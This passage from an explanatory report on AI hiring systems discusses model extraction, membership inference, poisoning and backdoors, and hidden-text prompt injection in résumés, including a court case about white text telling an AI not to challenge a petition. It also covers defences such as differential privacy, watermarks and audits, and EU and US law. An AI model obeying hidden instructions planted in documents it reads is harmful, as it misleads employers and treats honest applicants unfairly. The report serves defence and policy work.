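Rounding the scores gives limited protection. In the worked example, rounding to two decimal places gives 0.27, 0.50 and 0.73, from which the attacker would calculate weights of 0.995 and 1.989 instead of 1 and 2. With one decimal place, the certificate still appears to count twice as much as the degree. In experiments with larger models, Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding to four or five places had no effect on extraction. Rounding to two or three places weakened it, but the attacker still did much better than with accept-or-reject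 answers alone.

Returning only the decision protects the model better, but a recruiter who can't see that an applicant missed the cut-off by a hundredth has less reason to reconsider them.

### Altered answers and watermarks

The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that AI companies subtly alter their models' responses to suspected distillers (people who train a copy of a model on its answers), so that the responses make poor training material. Liu and colleagues tested three methods of this kind and found that their effect depended on how the attacker trained the copy. The most consistent method reduced the copy's performance only modestly.

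A hiring vendor shouldn't do this on live applications, even if the method improves. If it wrongly suspected a customer of copying the model, it would send that customer false assessments of real job applicants.

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's output. *DistillGuard* notes that it is meant to detect copying, not prevent it, because a model trained on watermarked text may inherit the pattern. In tests by Liu and colleagues, copies often did not inherit the pattern. With one of the three watermarking methods, the copy sometimes showed less evidence of a watermark than a copy trained on unmarked answers.

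Attackers can also rewrite the answers before training on them. Translating the text into French and back weakened one watermark's signal, but it also lowered the copy's accuracy from 58.1% to 48.6% and its similarity score from 0.377 to 0.088. Watermarks suit written assessments better than scores or verdicts, which leave almost no room to hide a pattern.

### Differential privacy and deletion

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's record can affect a trained model. A training method M, which includes some randomness, is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record and any set S of possible results,

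Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A smaller ε means that including someone's record makes less difference to the result. δ allows for a very small chance that this limit fails. If δ is 0, an attacker who starts out 50% sure that a person's record is in the data can use the model to become at most 73% sure when ε = 1, and at most 52.5% sure when ε = 0.1.

The protection comes from adding noise, which reduces accuracy most for small groups. The simplest case is a count. Suppose an employer releases the number of people it hired who have a certain trait, and the total number with that trait is already public. The standard method adds random noise to the number hired, with an average size of 1/ε.

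| Setting | Average error in the hiring rate, 20 people with a rare certificate | Average error, 2,000 people with a common trait |
|---|---|---|
| ε = 1 | 5 percentage points | 0.05 points |
| ε = 0.1 | 50 points | 0.5 points |

Developers of real models add the noise during training, so the loss of accuracy will differ, but it is again likely to be larger for applicants with unusual backgrounds. Differential privacy also does not stop someone from copying the finished model.

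A vendor could start with the usual techniques against overfitting. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* concludes that these can give strong protection in practice with no loss of accuracy. Unlike differential privacy, they don't guarantee a limit on what an attacker can learn.

Deleting old applications protects people from ordinary breaches. The researchers say the McHire flaw gave access to every chat with anyone who had ever applied to McDonald's through the system. If so, deleting chats after a year or two would have removed many of those records before anyone found the flaw.

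Deleting a record from the database doesn't remove its influence on a model already trained on it. The surest way to remove that influence is to retrain the model without the record. Retraining takes less computation if the vendor has split its data among 100 small models, as in the voting defence against poisoning, because only one of them has to be retrained. However, the vendor may need old records to investigate poisoned data or answer a discrimination complaint.

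### Secrecy and outside audits

An auditor testing a hiring system for fairness and someone trying to copy it both submit many résumés that differ in one detail and compare the scores. Rhea and colleagues audited personality-prediction software this way. A strict query limit might have stopped their audit, but a competitor could have avoided the limit by spreading the same queries over several accounts.

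Explanations create a similar conflict. A rejected applicant might reasonably want to know what would have changed the decision, such as another year of experience. Researchers call this a counterfactual explanation. An attacker can use it to estimate where the boundary between rejection and acceptance lies. *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations* (2020) tested this on models for income, reoffending and credit default. In one test, an attacker with explanations made a better copy of the model than one with eight times as many answers but no explanations. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a review, also finds that explanations reduce the number of queries an attacker needs.

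Vendors have a fair argument for some secrecy, because if they published every weight in a system that mostly counts keywords, applicants would know exactly which words to add. But hiding the weights from the public does little to stop a customer who can recover them with a few hundred queries, and it leaves honest applicants unable to challenge a mistake. Giving each rejected applicant one explanation also reveals little compared with an unlimited employer account, although many applicants could pool what they learn.

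Vendors could give approved auditors a separate account with a high query limit and full scores, but ban them from reusing the results to build a model. The auditors would submit test résumés, so they wouldn't need access to real applicants' data. They should also be free to publish their findings without the vendor's approval, so that the vendor can't control what the public learns.

Carroll and Curry found the McHire flaw in a review that took a few hours, after Paradox.ai's own penetration tests had missed it. They then had to email people at random because the company published no contact for reporting security problems. Paradox.ai has since announced a contact address and a programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws.

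## What does the law require of employers, vendors and applicants?

Few laws require anyone to test a hiring system against attacks. The EU's AI Act will require it from December 2027. EU data protection law already requires employers to secure applicants' data and check that the security works. American rules on hiring software mostly cover discrimination and transparency.

### Which tools the EU classes as high-risk

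The AI Act reserves its heaviest duties for high-risk systems. Annex III, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, includes among them systems intended "to analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates". According to the European Commission's *Employment* page, a tool that ranks applicants is high-risk even if recruiters can override it, and so is one that scores answers in an online assessment. A tool that only organises CVs into a searchable database is exempt, although hidden text can enter a hiring system at that step.

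The Commission's examples don't include a detector for hidden text. The closest example is a background-check tool that labels applicants as low, medium or high risk. The Commission classes the tool itself as high-risk because employers may drop flagged applicants before anyone reads their files. A detector that labels people as cheats would work similarly. Software that strips out hidden text and passes on the rest looks more like the exempt CV organiser, so employers may have a legal reason to clean résumés instead of flagging them.

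Adding a human reviewer doesn't take a tool out of the high-risk class, according to *Employment Spotlight*, a summary of the European Commission's draft guidelines by the law firm McCann FitzGerald. Angene (2026), in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, interprets the guidelines to mean that classification depends on whether the tool materially influences the decision. Both are lawyers' interpretations of a draft. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) state that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively.

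### What Article 15 requires

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure to an "appropriate" level throughout their lives. The text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page names four kinds of attack that providers must, where appropriate, prevent, detect and respond to:

- data poisoning, such as fake résumés or false "hired" labels in the training data
- model poisoning, such as a backdoor in a base model that the vendor downloaded
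- adversarial examples or model evasion
- confidentiality attacks, which would presumably include model extraction and membership inference

It also requires providers to deal with feedback loops in systems that keep learning after sale.

Article 15 doesn't name prompt injection, but its wording on evasion covers inputs designed to make the model err, and a hidden command is such an input. A made-up job listed in visible text is harder to classify, because a model that treats a well-written lie as true hasn't necessarily malfunctioned. The article also requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties", a term that may not cover a recruiter who uses a valid account to mislabel records. The sentence on data poisoning has no such limit, so it probably covers that recruiter.

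*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al., 2025) compares the Act's provisions on these two subjects with research on machine learning and finds shortcomings in them. The paper points out that the Act treats changes in output caused by an attack separately from accidental ones. If a candidate's score changes because they saved the same résumé in another format, the rules on errors and faults apply.

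The law firm Lewis Silkin notes that the security measures only have to be proportionate to the risk. The article gives no maximum attack success rate. Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems before sale against metrics and thresholds defined in advance, but providers set these themselves.

### Vendors build, employers supervise

The company that develops a hiring system and sells it under its own name is the provider, and the employer that uses it is the deployer. The provider must meet Article 15, document the system and assess whether it complies. For recruitment systems the provider does this assessment itself, so no outside body has to confirm that the defences work.

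The employer has to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, keep its logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it is in use. It must also make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and representative.

An employer can become a provider, for example by turning a general chatbot into a résumé-ranking tool. Under the European Union's 2026 amendment, the original developer must then supply documentation, disclose known failure modes and give access for testing, unless it has clearly stated that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A vendor that builds on another company's model must have a written agreement with that company on information and technical access. Fines for breaking these rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller companies.

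### The delay to December 2027

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amendment, adopted on 8 July 2026, moved them to 2 December 2027 for recruitment and the other uses in Annex III. According to the European Union's official text, the reasons were late technical standards and guidance, and delays in setting up national authorities.

Systems already on the market by that date are exempt from the new duties until their design changes significantly. A vendor could launch a screening tool in November 2027 and keep selling it unchanged. Replacing the underlying language model would probably count as a significant change, but retraining the same model on new applications is harder to classify. The rule gives vendors a reason to keep an old design, including its weaknesses. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

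A company that follows a harmonised standard, one the EU has formally recognised, is presumed to meet the part of the Act that the standard covers. The standard for Article 15's security duties, prEN 18282, was still a draft in May, when CEN-CENELEC sent it out for comment (*Artificial intelligence*, 2026). DIN, the German standards body, gives 15 July as the end of the public enquiry (*Artificial intelligence*, 2026). According to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence*, the draft covers the same attacks as Article 15.

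DIN's *Artificial intelligence* project page adds that the draft isn't specific to any sector and doesn't cover conventional cybersecurity. A vendor could therefore follow it and still have basic security weaknesses, such as a staff account with the password 123456.

A companion standard on quality management, EN 18286, is further along. CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) shows that voting on it closed in June 2026 but that it has not yet been harmonised. To save time, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) lets some drafts skip the final vote if the enquiry goes well, leaving comments for the next version. The standard-setting process has also drawn criticism, and the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports a request in November for the Commission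 to make it more transparent.

Vendors can already follow ETSI EN 304 223, a published AI security baseline with 13 principles that run from design to retirement (Help Net Security, *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI*, 2026). It names both data poisoning and indirect prompt injection. Following it is good preparation for the AI Act but doesn't by itself establish compliance.

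The amendment also lets a system satisfy Article 15's security rules by meeting those of the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on products with digital elements. A hiring service that runs entirely on the web may fall outside that law, so some vendors won't be able to use this route.

### Data protection law already applies

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to protect personal data in proportion to the risk and to test their safeguards regularly. The AI Act leaves those duties in place. They apply to the applicant database as well as the model, so they cover weak passwords and missing permission checks, which the draft standard leaves out.

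Under the GDPR, an employer must report a data breach to the regulator within 72 hours unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. It must also tell applicants if the risk to them is high. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and no longer requiring reports of lower-risk breaches. A breach includes unauthorised access and alteration as well as theft, so the term covers an intruder editing a rival's record but probably not an applicant hiding text in their own résumé.

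American breach law is narrower. Every state has a notification law, but many apply only when a name is exposed together with something like a Social Security number or bank details. Names, email addresses and phone numbers, the kind of data exposed in the McHire case, often wouldn't be enough to require notice.

The GDPR also restricts decisions that significantly affect someone and are made solely by software. When it allows such a decision under a contract or with consent, the person can ask for human review and contest the result. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be such a decision if the company receiving it relies on it heavily. That case concerned loans, but the same reasoning could apply to an applicant score that recruiters rarely question.

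### American rules on bias and notice

Federal law bans discrimination in hiring whether a person or a program makes the decision. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, a neutral-looking test can be unlawful if it screens out one race or sex disproportionately and the employer can't show that the test is job-related and necessary. In an April 2025 executive order, the president told federal agencies to give such cases low priority. The order didn't change the statute, so applicants can still sue.

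Vendors may be liable too. In 2024 a federal judge in California allowed Derek Mobley to pursue a claim that the software company Workday had acted as an agent of the employers whose jobs he applied for. The judge didn't decide whether Workday had discriminated.

Colorado replaced its AI law before it took effect. The original start date was postponed from February 2026 to 30 June, according to Lowenstein Sandler. On 14 May the governor signed a narrower law, SB 26-189, which starts on 1 January 2027. The new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) says the law requires transparency and documentation, and gives rights to people affected when a tool materially influences a decision. It also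 says a lawsuit by x.AI could delay the start. The law covers job applicants who live in Colorado. Proskauer advises employers to work out which notices, records and review processes they will need.

California's civil rights rules, in force since October 2025, apply existing discrimination law to automated hiring tools and require employers to keep the related records for four years. They don't require bias testing, but a court can consider whether an employer did any. The state's separate privacy rules require annual cybersecurity audits from businesses whose data handling poses a significant risk. The first reports are due in April 2028.

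Since 2023, New York City has barred employers from using an automated tool to substantially assist or replace human decision-making in hiring unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit. The audit compares results by sex, race and ethnicity, so it can miss bias against older or disabled applicants.

| Law | Security testing | Bias testing |
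|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, from 2 December 2027 | Required of providers, with no fixed attacks or pass mark | Providers must examine their data for bias |
| GDPR | Regular testing of safeguards required | Not specifically required |
| US federal discrimination law | Not required | Not required, but biased results can be unlawful |
| Colorado SB 26-189, from 1 January 2027 | Not among the duties these law firms describe | Not among the duties these law firms describe |
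| California civil rights rules | Not required | Not required, but can count as evidence |
| California privacy rules | Cybersecurity audits for some businesses | Not required |
| New York City audit law | Not required | Required every year |

### When a defence causes the unlawful rejection

An employer that automatically rejects everyone a detector flags is using the detector as a hiring test. In the EU, a person the detector wrongly flags can ask for the data held about them and have mistakes corrected.

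The risk is greater if the detector makes more mistakes about some groups. Suppose 1,000 honest people from each of two groups apply, and it wrongly flags 10 in the first and 40 in the second. The pass rates are 99% and 96%. US regulators often use a four-fifths rule, which treats a pass rate below 80% of the best group's as a warning sign. The second group's pass rate is 97% of the first's, so a bias audit based on pass rates would find little wrong, even though the second group is falsely flagged four times as often. To detect this difference, employers need to compare the rates of false flags.

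A balanced final result may not protect the employer. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), Black employees had failed a written test for promotion more often than white employees, but the state had still promoted a good share of the Black candidates. The US Supreme Court ruled that this was no defence to a claim about the test. A detector that removes applicants before ranking is similar to that test.

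None of the detection studies described earlier measured false flags by race, sex or disability. Zhang and colleagues found differences in flagging by education and occupation, but they counted correct and mistaken flags together, so the differences are only a reason to check whether false flags vary between groups.

A vendor that shares cheating flags between employers takes a further risk, because the flags might count as background reports under the US Fair Credit Reporting Act. An employer that gets such a report from an outside company must show it to the applicant before rejecting them because of it.

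Mintz advises employers to test screening tools regularly for manipulated or biased results and to keep records in case someone challenges a decision. For a flagged résumé, useful records would include the original file, the text that triggered the flag and the applicant's explanation.

### What applicants risk

The AI Act imposes duties on companies that supply or use these systems, not on job applicants. The Commission also classifies tools that help candidates tailor their CVs as not high-risk.

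The most likely penalty for hiding text in a résumé is rejection, which employers can usually impose without going to court. There seems to be no published judgment against an applicant for hidden text. The closest decided case that Mintz describes is from Brazil, where a court fined two lawyers for a petition with white text telling the court's AI not to challenge it. Lawyers owe a court duties that applicants don't owe an employer, so the case is a weak guide to hiring.

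Liability for misrepresentation normally requires a false statement. A hidden list of skills the applicant really has would be hard to treat as false, and a command to the model isn't a statement of fact. Fraud also requires dishonesty, so someone who didn't know their template contained hidden text shouldn't be guilty of it.

Inventing experience is much riskier, whether the text is hidden or visible. Jon Andrewes lied about his degrees and career to become chief executive of an English hospice. He received a two-year prison sentence in 2017, and in 2022 the UK Supreme Court restored an order for him to pay £96,737. Most people who exaggerate on a résumé never face prosecution, but they can lose the job years later. In Germany, an employer can rescind a contract if deliberate deception led it to sign.

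In the United States, lying on a job application can also weaken a worker's later claim against the employer. The Supreme Court held in *McKennon v. Nashville Banner* (1995) that misconduct an employer discovers after dismissing a worker doesn't defeat a discrimination claim, but generally rules out reinstatement and limits back pay. That case involved copied documents, and lower courts have applied the same rule to false résumés.
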